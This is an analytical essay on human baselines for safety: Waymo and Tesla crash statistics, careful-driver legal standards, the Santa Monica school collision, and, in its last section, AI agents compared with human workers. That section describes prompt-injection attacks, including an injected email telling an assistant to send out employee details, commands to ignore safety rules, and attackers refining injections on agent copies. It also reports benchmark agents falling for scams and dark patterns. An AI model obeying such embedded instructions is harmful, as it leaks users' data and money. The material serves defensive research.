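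If San Francisco's benchmark were the IIHS study's 1.28, raised to about 1.9 for unreported crashes, the total of expected crashes would drop to about 626 and Waymo's reduction would be 71 per cent. Keeping Waymo's San Francisco figure but dropping the correction for unreported crashes everywhere gives a reduction of 74 per cent. Making both changes gives 57 per cent, which is surely too harsh on Waymo, because its own count includes injuries that people merely alleged. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends a good deal on the benchmark, but none of these changes comes close to reversing it.

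Waymo's results look even better for serious injuries, the subject of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes, a reduction of 95 per cent, which works out at 58 expected and 3 observed. Although 3 is a small number, it is far enough below 58 to show a large reduction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85 to 99 per cent if the benchmark is treated as exact. One weakness is that Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

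The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reaches a similar conclusion from earlier data but concedes that the analysis would be more credible if someone other than Waymo did it. The raw data are public, and the IIHS study has since provided some of that independent analysis, although it also relies on Waymo for the mileage data.

Before Waymo releases a new version of its system, it argues in a separate safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses the road record afterwards to check the safety case, and does not present the crash comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough.

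### Why the insurers' institute found a smaller reduction

The IIHS study's 68 per cent and Waymo's 82 per cent measure different outcomes, so the first is not an independent correction of the second. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's. They found rates of 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, against 0.67 and 3.77 in Waymo's data. Waymo counts more injuries for both its own cars and human drivers, by about the same factor, so the percentage hardly changes.

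This close agreement is partly luck. Seven of the 64 Waymo crashes had an unknown injury level, and the study did not count them as injury crashes. Counting such crashes as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers gives a reduction of 75 per cent.

The overall reduction of 68 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. It relies on a human rate of 4.06, which weights each city by how much people drive there. People in the study drove about as much in Los Angeles as in Phoenix, whereas Waymo drove more than five times as much in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives 3.84, and a reduction of 67 per cent. Reporting rules also favour Waymo, because police in Arizona record crashes with damage of $300 or more, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. This makes Phoenix's human drivers look somewhat worse than they would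 under the other states' rules.

The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 or 4 per cent higher in Austin, depending on rounding. The Austin figure rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate there runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, and with one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate. Kidd, who co-wrote the study, told the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2026) that 64 crashes were too few to support claims that Waymo drives better in one city than another.

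Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. That doesn't contradict the IIHS study, which had almost no Austin data. Insurers typically handle sparse local data by blending a city's own record with evidence from elsewhere, giving the local record more weight as it grows. Jang applied this method to 116 million Waymo miles in four cities and gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Jang also notes that, unlike with human drivers, a software update can change how every car in the fleet drives overnight, so even a long record may describe software that is no longer in use.

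### The claim that Waymo is 5.5 times worse

The Center for Auto Safety made its claim in a podcast episode, whose notes describe Waymo as more hazardous than "comparable human-driven cars". The notes do not show the calculation, but they link to IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model*. The human baseline therefore probably comes from that table, perhaps from the models most like Waymo's Jaguars.

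The idea behind this is reasonable, because a new luxury car protects people better than an old hatchback, and a robotaxi company shouldn't get credit for buying expensive cars. But the table counts only driver deaths, not those of passengers, pedestrians or cyclists, because IIHS uses it to compare vehicles and every crashed vehicle has a driver. A Waymo has no driver, so anyone who dies in a crash with one is a passenger, a pedestrian or cyclist, or somebody in or on another vehicle. If the Center took its human figure from this table, it can't have counted the same kind of death for Waymos and for human drivers.

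The effect is large. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* gives an average of 37 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years (one vehicle registered for one year). If a typical car covers 11,000 miles a year, that is about 0.34 driver deaths per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted every human-driven vehicle involved in a crash that killed anyone and found about 2.2 per 100 million miles on the surface streets of Waymo's cities, more than six times the first figure. Different roads and vehicles explain some of this gap, but much of it comes from counting everyone who dies instead of drivers alone. If someone compared all the deaths in a robotaxi's crashes with the driver deaths in the IIHS table, a robotaxi with exactly the average human record on those streets would look more than six times worse than average. So a ratio of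 5.5 could arise even if the robotaxi were no more dangerous than a human driver.

Registered vehicle years are a second problem, unless the Center converted them to miles. IIHS divides the deaths in federal records for 2021 to 2024 by vehicle registrations, which makes sense for private cars that drive similar distances. Robotaxis operate for most of the day. If each covered 55,000 miles a year, five times as many as a typical car, they would have five times as many deaths per registered vehicle at the same risk per mile.

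IIHS also publishes a rate for drivers killed in other vehicles that collide with a given model. That rate would be a closer match for a driverless car, but it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who matter a great deal in cities. A fair version of the Center's comparison would count everyone killed, per mile, in crashes on city streets involving cars of similar age and price. Even then, there would be too few deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars to support a ratio as precise as 5.5.

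### Why deaths cannot settle it yet

Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, one would expect 50 million miles to produce

50 × 4,895 / 222,000 ≈ 1.1 fatal crashes.

If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33). For an observed count of zero, the upper end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is 3.7 events. Dividing by the expected 1.1 fatal crashes gives an interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate of zero to about 3.3 times the human rate, so its record was compatible with being anywhere from much safer than human drivers to about three times as deadly.

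At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in about 6 fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test. But its "serious injury or worse" category includes them and contains about three crashes, so no more than three of the crashes with police reports on file can have been fatal.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
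|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.004 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

These intervals are rough because the human rate comes from slightly different places and years, but they show how fragile a conclusion about deaths would be. Waymo's record would barely count as better than the human one by the usual statistical standard with zero or one fatal crash, and would not with two or three. The count includes every crash in which somebody hits a Waymo, whoever is at fault, so a single fatal crash in which a speeding driver hit a stopped robotaxi could change the conclusion.

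Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that Waymo's cars would avoid many kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, but the simulation can't show whether the cars would have fatal crashes of kinds that human drivers don't.

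### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims have a big advantage over crash reports as a record of human driving, because people who are owed money have a reason to report. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. They used one benchmark for all insured vehicles and another for only the newest, from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have features such as automatic braking.

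As Jang reports, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. The expected numbers below follow from the published reductions.

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected, all vehicles | Reduction | Expected, newest vehicles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | about 64 | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | about 20 | 90% |

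Newer cars had roughly 14 to 20 per cent fewer claims, but using them as the benchmark changed Waymo's reduction by only two percentage points. This is partly because a system with a tenth as many claims as its benchmark will still show a reduction close to 90 per cent if the benchmark falls by a fifth. For a system only 15 per cent better than the average car, the same switch could eliminate the advantage.

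The bodily injury figure rests on two claims against 20 expected, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about 64 per cent to one of 99 per cent. Liability claims also measure something narrower than crashes. If another driver runs into the back of a waiting robotaxi, that driver's insurer normally pays, and no claim is recorded against Waymo. The IIHS study includes such a collision in Waymo's total if it was serious enough to be reported to the police, and two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended the robotaxi made up 13 of its 64 cases. The claims study is therefore closer to a measure of blame, which may be why its reductions are larger. The crash data still show reductions too, and because the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two studies using the same method would be.

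### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla has published crash comparisons for years, the best known of which cover Autopilot, driver-assistance software that a person has to supervise. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. By these figures, a Tesla on Autopilot travels about nine times as far between crashes as the average US car.

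Critics object to three differences between Tesla's Autopilot crash figures and the national average they are compared with. Drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, while the national average includes city streets. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Finally, critics say Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones. That kind of mismatch can be large. In Waymo's cities, airbags go off in human-driven cars about 1.06 times per million miles, roughly a quarter of the rate of police-reported crashes in the IIHS study. All three differences make Tesla's advantage look larger than it is.

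Tesla's own figure for its cars without Autopilot is a better baseline than the national one because it covers similar vehicles and the same sort of crash. Using it reduces Autopilot's advantage from ninefold to about 6.4-fold. However, the two groups of miles still differ in the roads driven and the conditions at the time. A driver can switch Autopilot on for an easy stretch and take over when the traffic gets difficult, which leaves the hardest miles in the comparison group.

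Even if roads and vehicles were perfectly matched, these figures would differ from Waymo's in a more basic way because they measure a driver and software working together. Whenever an attentive driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the software's record improves, so the figures can't show how the software would do alone.

Some critics argue that Tesla's robotaxis should be compared with taxi drivers rather than the average driver. They cite a study of New York accident records in which taxi and livery drivers had crash rates a third lower than other drivers. By that standard, a robotaxi that crashed four times as often as the average driver would crash six times as often as a taxi driver. The objection also applies to Waymo, though much less strongly. If the human rate in the IIHS study were a third lower, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 68 per cent to about 53. Waymo replies that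 nobody publishes crashes and mileage for taxis or ride-hailing in a form that outsiders can check.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage, the other companies' crash rates can't be calculated or compared with any baseline. Where a crash rate is available, the human average used for comparison includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a driverless car "safe", because it compares the car with how people do drive, not with how well a person could.

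## The careful driver as the baseline

Drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the average human crash rate, which can make that average a weak standard for an automated car. Suppose that in one city, sober and attentive people drive 90 per cent of the miles and have 3 crashes per million miles, while impaired or distracted people drive the rest and have 13 per million. The average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 13 = 4 crashes per million miles. An automated car with 3.5 would beat this average, but a sober, attentive driver who switched to it would be taking on more risk.

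Some lawmakers and companies use a reference driver, a modelled or legally defined person who drives as people ought to. Nobody can look up this driver's crash rate, because police records don't show how many miles people drive carefully. Someone therefore has to decide how the careful driver behaves, and the hardest question is whether the driver starts taking care when a danger appears or earlier.

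### The careful driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under the section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first baseline is a norm for how well the car should drive, and the second is a prediction of what would happen without it. In the invented city, a car with 3.5 crashes per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced average driving, but it would not match the careful drivers' rate of 3. A car with 2.5 would meet the norm but could still increase total crashes by adding traffic.

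According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government published draft safety principles in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), that closed on 9 September. The draft sets a standard "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. The government rejected the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are impaired or distracted and people who can drive well but don't always take care. It rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined one, and because requiring more than international rules do could delay the cars and their benefits.

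The draft sets no numerical target, though some people had suggested one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that crash figures become available only after a car has been approved. The draft lists ten principles, mostly about how the cars should behave. They should obey traffic law, adapt to road and weather conditions, and take particular care around children and other vulnerable people. They should also "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", so the careful driver's duties begin before an emergency. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

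This is close to a driving test, and British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard well above the average driver's ability.

The British government reasons that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the cars together will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is weaker for software than for people. An examiner who spends less than an hour with a learner can assume that the learner would recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because nearly everyone would. Software might pass the whole test and still fail at something no examiner thought to check.

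The United Nations adopted the same kind of standard in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), its rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft that the British consultation quotes is more exact. It requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", and calls this a general concept. The word "careful" is worth keeping because one British objection to using the average driver as the baseline is that competent people can be careless.

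According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the new UN Regulation No. 185 relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They could model a reference driver, list good behaviours or combine the two, with no approach presumed better. Two manufacturers could then satisfy the same rule using quite different definitions of a careful driver.

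### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's best-known reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation in which road users will collide unless somebody reacts. The simulation has four steps:

1. The clock starts. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure a reaction. The model uses the first surprising evidence of a conflict, such as a car beginning to drift out of its lane.
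2. The driver reacts. Surprising evidence builds up until the modelled driver responds. Waymo's researchers fitted the response times to data from unimpaired people who had their eyes on the road.
3. The driver tries to avoid the collision. Slides by Waymo's Trent Victor list three attempts: braking, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right. The simulation keeps whichever turns out best.
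4. The simulation gives the outcome. If there is still a collision, evaluators can compare its speed and likely injuries with those of the automated car.

For a driver who only brakes, simple mechanics gives a rough version of the impact speed. Let v be the car's speed when the danger appears, D the distance to it, t the time before braking starts and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. Then

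impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − vt)),

and if the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. NIEON provides the response time t. It takes v and D from the situation at the start of the conflict, so the modelled driver can react sooner or later but can't have approached more slowly.

Within that limit, NIEON is a demanding standard. Real people look away from the road, and they don't get three attempts. The Robot Report describes a simulation in which Waymo put the model into fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. NIEON prevented 62 per cent of them and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. (The 82 per cent from the Chandler simulation mentioned earlier probably covers a different selection of crashes.)

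Waymo also uses NIEON when deciding whether its software is ready for release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a test in which the software faces conflicts that other road users start. Waymo then compares the software's collisions, and those that cause injury, with NIEON's. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the modelled driver's response time, so an outsider would need to know that time to judge how good a driver the software has to match.

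Passing the collision avoidance test isn't enough for release, because Waymo combines several methods, each with its own criteria. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats collision avoidance separately from competence in routine driving. That division makes sense for engineers, but it puts slowing down near a school under routine driving. The result of a test that starts with the conflict doesn't reflect whether the software would have slowed down earlier.

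In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD ("reference driver"), developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. ReD keeps updating its estimate of what other road users will do and chooses its evasive manoeuvre as the situation develops. It needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. Waymo says ReD can also model "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict.

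That would fill the main gap in NIEON, but there is little published evidence for it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), an earlier paper from the same collaboration, tests the model in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane, and another vehicle fails to yield at an intersection. None involves a pedestrian, let alone one hidden behind a parked car. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test such cases.

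### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV.

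According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB also gives 17 mph as the car's approach speed. The other two speeds are Waymo's, and the 14 mph figure comes from a simulation.

A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, which matters a great deal to a child it hits. A slightly faster reaction could account for the difference in speed. If the software and the person both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3. A car at 17 mph covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo is claiming that its software braked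 about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is believable.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that quick braking is the wrong thing to compare. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a model like NIEON leaves out the caution a driver should take before the child becomes visible. In his view, a child stepping out from between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would allow for. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he said that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off or taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

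NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asks much the same question in the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the scene, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

The simple formula shows how much difference a little caution could have made. If the modelled human takes one second to start braking, and hits the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, she must have appeared about 8.9 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance, the braking force and each driver's response time fixed, and varies the approach speed.

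| Approach speed | Attentive human | Waymo's software |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | Hits her at about 3 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A person with ordinary reactions driving at 14 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo car did, and at 13 mph would not have hit her at all. The 13 mph result holds for any response time between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. Waymo's software would have stopped the car in time from 15 mph, and this result depends even less on the assumptions. If the brakes could slow the car from 17 to 6 mph in a certain distance, they could stop it from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph in the same distance.

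The result therefore depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts when the girl comes into view, both drivers are already doing 17 mph, and the software does better because it brakes faster. But the human driver can choose a speed if the comparison starts when the car turns into 24th Street, with the school behind it and a queue of cars ahead. A driver who chose 13 mph would have had no collision.

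But nobody has shown that a careful driver would have chosen 13 mph. The NTSB places the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, well above the car's speed. The car was also about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before, but moderate acceleration over those 40 feet could also have taken it from 15 to 17 mph.

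Investigators could get better evidence by measuring how fast people drive past that queue on school mornings and asking driving examiners what speed they would expect. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. The video would also show how much of the danger was visible from the corner.

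### A duty of care in each case

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that the law treat a "computer driver" much as it treats a human one. The computer driver would owe other road users a duty of care, and the manufacturer would be liable for a breach. Negligence depends on whether the driver took reasonable care on the occasion in question, and thousands of earlier safe trips are no defence. In the Santa Monica case, the main question would be whether 17 mph was reasonable beside that queue, which Waymo's 14 mph figure wouldn't settle.

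Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* extends the idea from liability to operation. He wants a robotaxi to be as safe as a careful and competent person in every specific situation, not just on average. His example is Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, even after the company had tried to fix the fault. Waymo answered criticism in Austin partly by citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Koopman replies that a person with an excellent record still gets a ticket for passing a school bus. He wants Waymo to keep its cars away from buses that are loading or unloading children until it can show that the fault is gone.

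The best reply is that such a rule could lead to more injuries if regulators used it to decide whether a fleet may operate. Software will make some mistakes that no careful person would make, while avoiding many that people make every day. Suppose a fleet has 200 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, and a careful driver would have avoided 30 of the 200. If regulators grounded the fleet until its engineers had eliminated those 30, and people drove the same distance instead, there would be 800 more injury crashes. Koopman concedes, in an exchange with a reader, that comparing incident by incident isn't optimal "on a purely utilitarian basis". He expects society to demand it anyway, but that prediction doesn't show that society would be right to do so.

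The conflict is smaller if the duty of care governs compensation and the overall record governs permission to drive. An injured child's family could then recover damages, and the company would have a reason to fix the fault while the rest of the fleet kept running. This works less well for a recurring fault that the company knows about. With the school buses, the company could have reduced the danger by avoiding certain streets at certain times, while losing little of the overall benefit. Koopman's narrow remedy is persuasive in that case, even for someone who cares only about the total number of injuries.

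Hindsight is a harder problem for the proposal. After a collision, it is easy to say that a careful driver would have been going 4 mph slower. Human drivers face the same unfairness in court, but a company can write down in advance how its software will drive. A regulator could ask how fast the software will pass a line of stopped cars outside a school, and judge that speed before anyone is hurt.

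### Which driver the public has in mind

DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research ran workshops for the British government on how people understand "careful and competent", according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). *Automated vehicles* reports that the six workshops found moderate support for the standard. People accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, which others liked. Participants tended to describe careful driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom in terms of crash statistics.

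In a survey, DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making automated cars safer than careful and competent drivers could raise public support significantly. An earlier government consultation proposed holding the cars to the standard of a competent and careful driver. Of those who responded, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

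The workshops give Koopman's prediction some support. People who think of safety as behaviour may well judge a robotaxi by what it did on a single occasion. But six workshops can't show how common that view is, or whether a good enough overall record would change it.

None of this research gives a figure for how much safer than human drivers people want the cars to be. Such a figure would also have to specify which human driver it refers to. In the invented city, "twice as safe as a human driver" means 2 crashes per million miles if the comparison is with the average driver, and 1.5 if it is with a sober, attentive one.

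## Human workers as the baseline for AI agents

A firm that wants to give an employee's work to an AI agent can argue much as a robotaxi company does. Firms already accept that employees fall for scams, delete the wrong files and occasionally steal, so they should also accept an agent that is no riskier than the employee who would otherwise do the job. This argument is reasonable, but it requires knowing how often employees fail. Office work has no records comparable to the police crash reports used to measure how often human drivers crash, and most of the evidence comes from experiments, many of them small.

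"No riskier" also covers several kinds of failure. An outsider can deceive the agent, or the agent can make an honest mistake, exceed its authority while trying to help, or act on a harmful aim of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the dangerous actions of a coding agent in almost the same way. Employees fail in all four ways too, but an agent might make fewer mistakes than employees and be worse at spotting scams, and a single average would hide these differences.

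### Being deceived

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser with a built-in agent, that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", was unlikely ever to be fully solved. (Social engineering means manipulating people into handing over money, data or access.) OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) extends the comparison by likening an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to that worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls a person in the same job should have, and to apply the same controls to the agent.

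The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that people can learn to spot scams, whereas OpenAI is responsible for fixing its agent. On this view, the analogy implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The objection doesn't apply to the advice about refund caps, which limit the loss whoever is at fault. It is stronger against treating the ordinary human rate as good enough. OpenAI's stated goal is higher than that rate, since it wants users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is closer to the careful driver than to the average one.

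The analogy also leaves out attacks that have no human equivalent. OpenAI reproduces an email that tells the reader's "assistant tool" it has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests on ChatGPT. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's vulnerability to scams doesn't predict its vulnerability to embedded commands. In its tests, an AI attacker posed as someone the user might trust and tried to talk 11 models into sending money or private data. In 160 Chinese-language tasks, the attacker succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and 84.3 per cent against the small model Qwen3-8B. When the attacker added direct commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules, its success rate rose to 42.5 per cent against GPT-6 but fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent against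 Claude Opus 4.6. An agent could therefore resist ordinary scams as well as people do and still be easy to hijack with embedded commands.

The closest comparisons between people and agents come from studies of "dark patterns", web designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared people with six agents on shopping and similar tasks. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added manipulative designs to 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents.

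| Test | People misled | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, 600 generated tasks | 31% | 60–79% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, 100 tasks from real websites | 33% | 55–71% |
| Guo and colleagues, 313 tasks | 33% | 32–38% |

The human rates in the two studies are almost the same, but agents did about twice as badly as people in the first and about as well as people in the second. This may be because Cuvin and colleagues let an agent attempt each generated task and used the result to make the design harder to resist. But they did this only once, and the agents did nearly as badly on designs taken from real websites.

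The details of the designs probably matter more. An agent running on GPT-5 fell for 89 per cent of the "social proof" designs in the first study, which use fake popularity to influence a choice, but only 7 per cent of those in the second. In Guo and colleagues' example, the fake popularity promotes a free trial, and the agent only has to press "No, thanks". Cuvin and colleagues used messages such as how many people were viewing an item, which can bias a choice between products. The agents also ran on different software. An agent's susceptibility to dark patterns is evidently not a single quantity that one study can measure, and an employer could not use either result to predict how an agent will do on the websites its staff use.

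Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference overall between people and agents (p = 0.18), but this doesn't show that they are equally good. The worst agent was 5 percentage points behind the human participants, and with roughly 300 trials on each side, the true gap could plausibly be 10 points. Nobody has set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable gap, needed to test whether that agent is non-inferior.

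People and agents can also fail at similar rates because of different weaknesses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people and several agents on the same 16 manipulative designs. People tended to fail because they skimmed the page or clicked out of habit, while agents failed because they put finishing the task first. When a website added an extra item to the basket, 70 per cent of the people who worked alone noticed and removed it. One agent noted the extra item and paid for it anyway. A scammer who knows that an agent is doing the buying can choose tricks that work on agents, so an average over tricks aimed at people may make the agent look safer than it is.

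The newest large test, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes no human results. It rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents running on six models to shop, invest or apply for jobs there. The agents went through with the scam in 11 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They were much more likely to pay (28 per cent) than to give away passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet (2 per cent). We don't know whether a purchasing clerk would do better. When asked directly whether a website was a scam, the same models identified 97 per cent of the scams, so most failures weren't due to an inability to recognise fraud.

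### What a fair comparison needs

None of the human participants in the dark-pattern studies was an employee doing a job. Guo and colleagues' 29 participants had a median age of 25 and were mostly well educated, and all shopped online at least once a week. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were easier to manipulate. Accounts staff might do worse than these participants if they are older or less educated, or better because they handle invoices every day.

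Training has to match as well. Many employers teach staff to recognise fraud, and it would be unfair to compare those staff with an agent that has had no warning. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate of three models by 24 percentage points. The warning also made the models slightly less likely to complete tasks on honest websites. A comparison should give the agent the instructions it would have at work and use employees who have had their usual training.

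Incentives and time are harder to reproduce. Guo and colleagues gave each participant a $15 gift card for about 45 minutes, and Tang and colleagues paid $25 an hour and supplied fictional personal details. Nobody in either study risked losing a job over a careless click. Some participants in Guo and colleagues' study said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex. They may do the same when shopping at home but not when handling a supplier's contract. A comparison meant for a particular job should use that job's deadline and stakes.

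An employee and an agent can face different tasks even on identical websites. In Guo and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and software automatically answered "yes" when it asked for permission. Tang and colleagues treated the same behaviour as ending the task and handing control back to the user. An employee who asks a manager before paying a strange fee has done the right thing, but an agent gets no credit for asking if the experimenters' software always approves. A study should therefore give both the employee and the agent a realistic person to ask.

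### Retrying an attack

Attackers can probably retry with less effort against an agent than against a person, although there is more evidence about how they can retry than about how much effort it takes. OpenAI built an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker writes a malicious message, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on how the copy reasoned and acted. It can repeat this several times before choosing a final attack.

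An attacker can test messages on a copy of an AI agent before targeting the real one, which isn't possible with a human target such as a finance director. Each failed attempt on a real person may also put that person on guard, whereas a fresh copy of an agent has no record of earlier attempts. If one message in 50 works on an agent, an attacker who tries 50 different messages in private has about a 64 per cent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and need only send that one to the victim's agent. A human benchmark that counts one attempt per person would miss this advantage.

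Outside attackers have a harder time than OpenAI's own attacker, which can read reasoning that the company hides from users. Developers can also rehearse attacks. OpenAI trains new versions of its agent on the attacks it finds, and one update can protect every user, which a staff training course cannot do. Still, a fair test should allow the attacker as many private attempts against the agent as a real attacker could make.

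### Making mistakes

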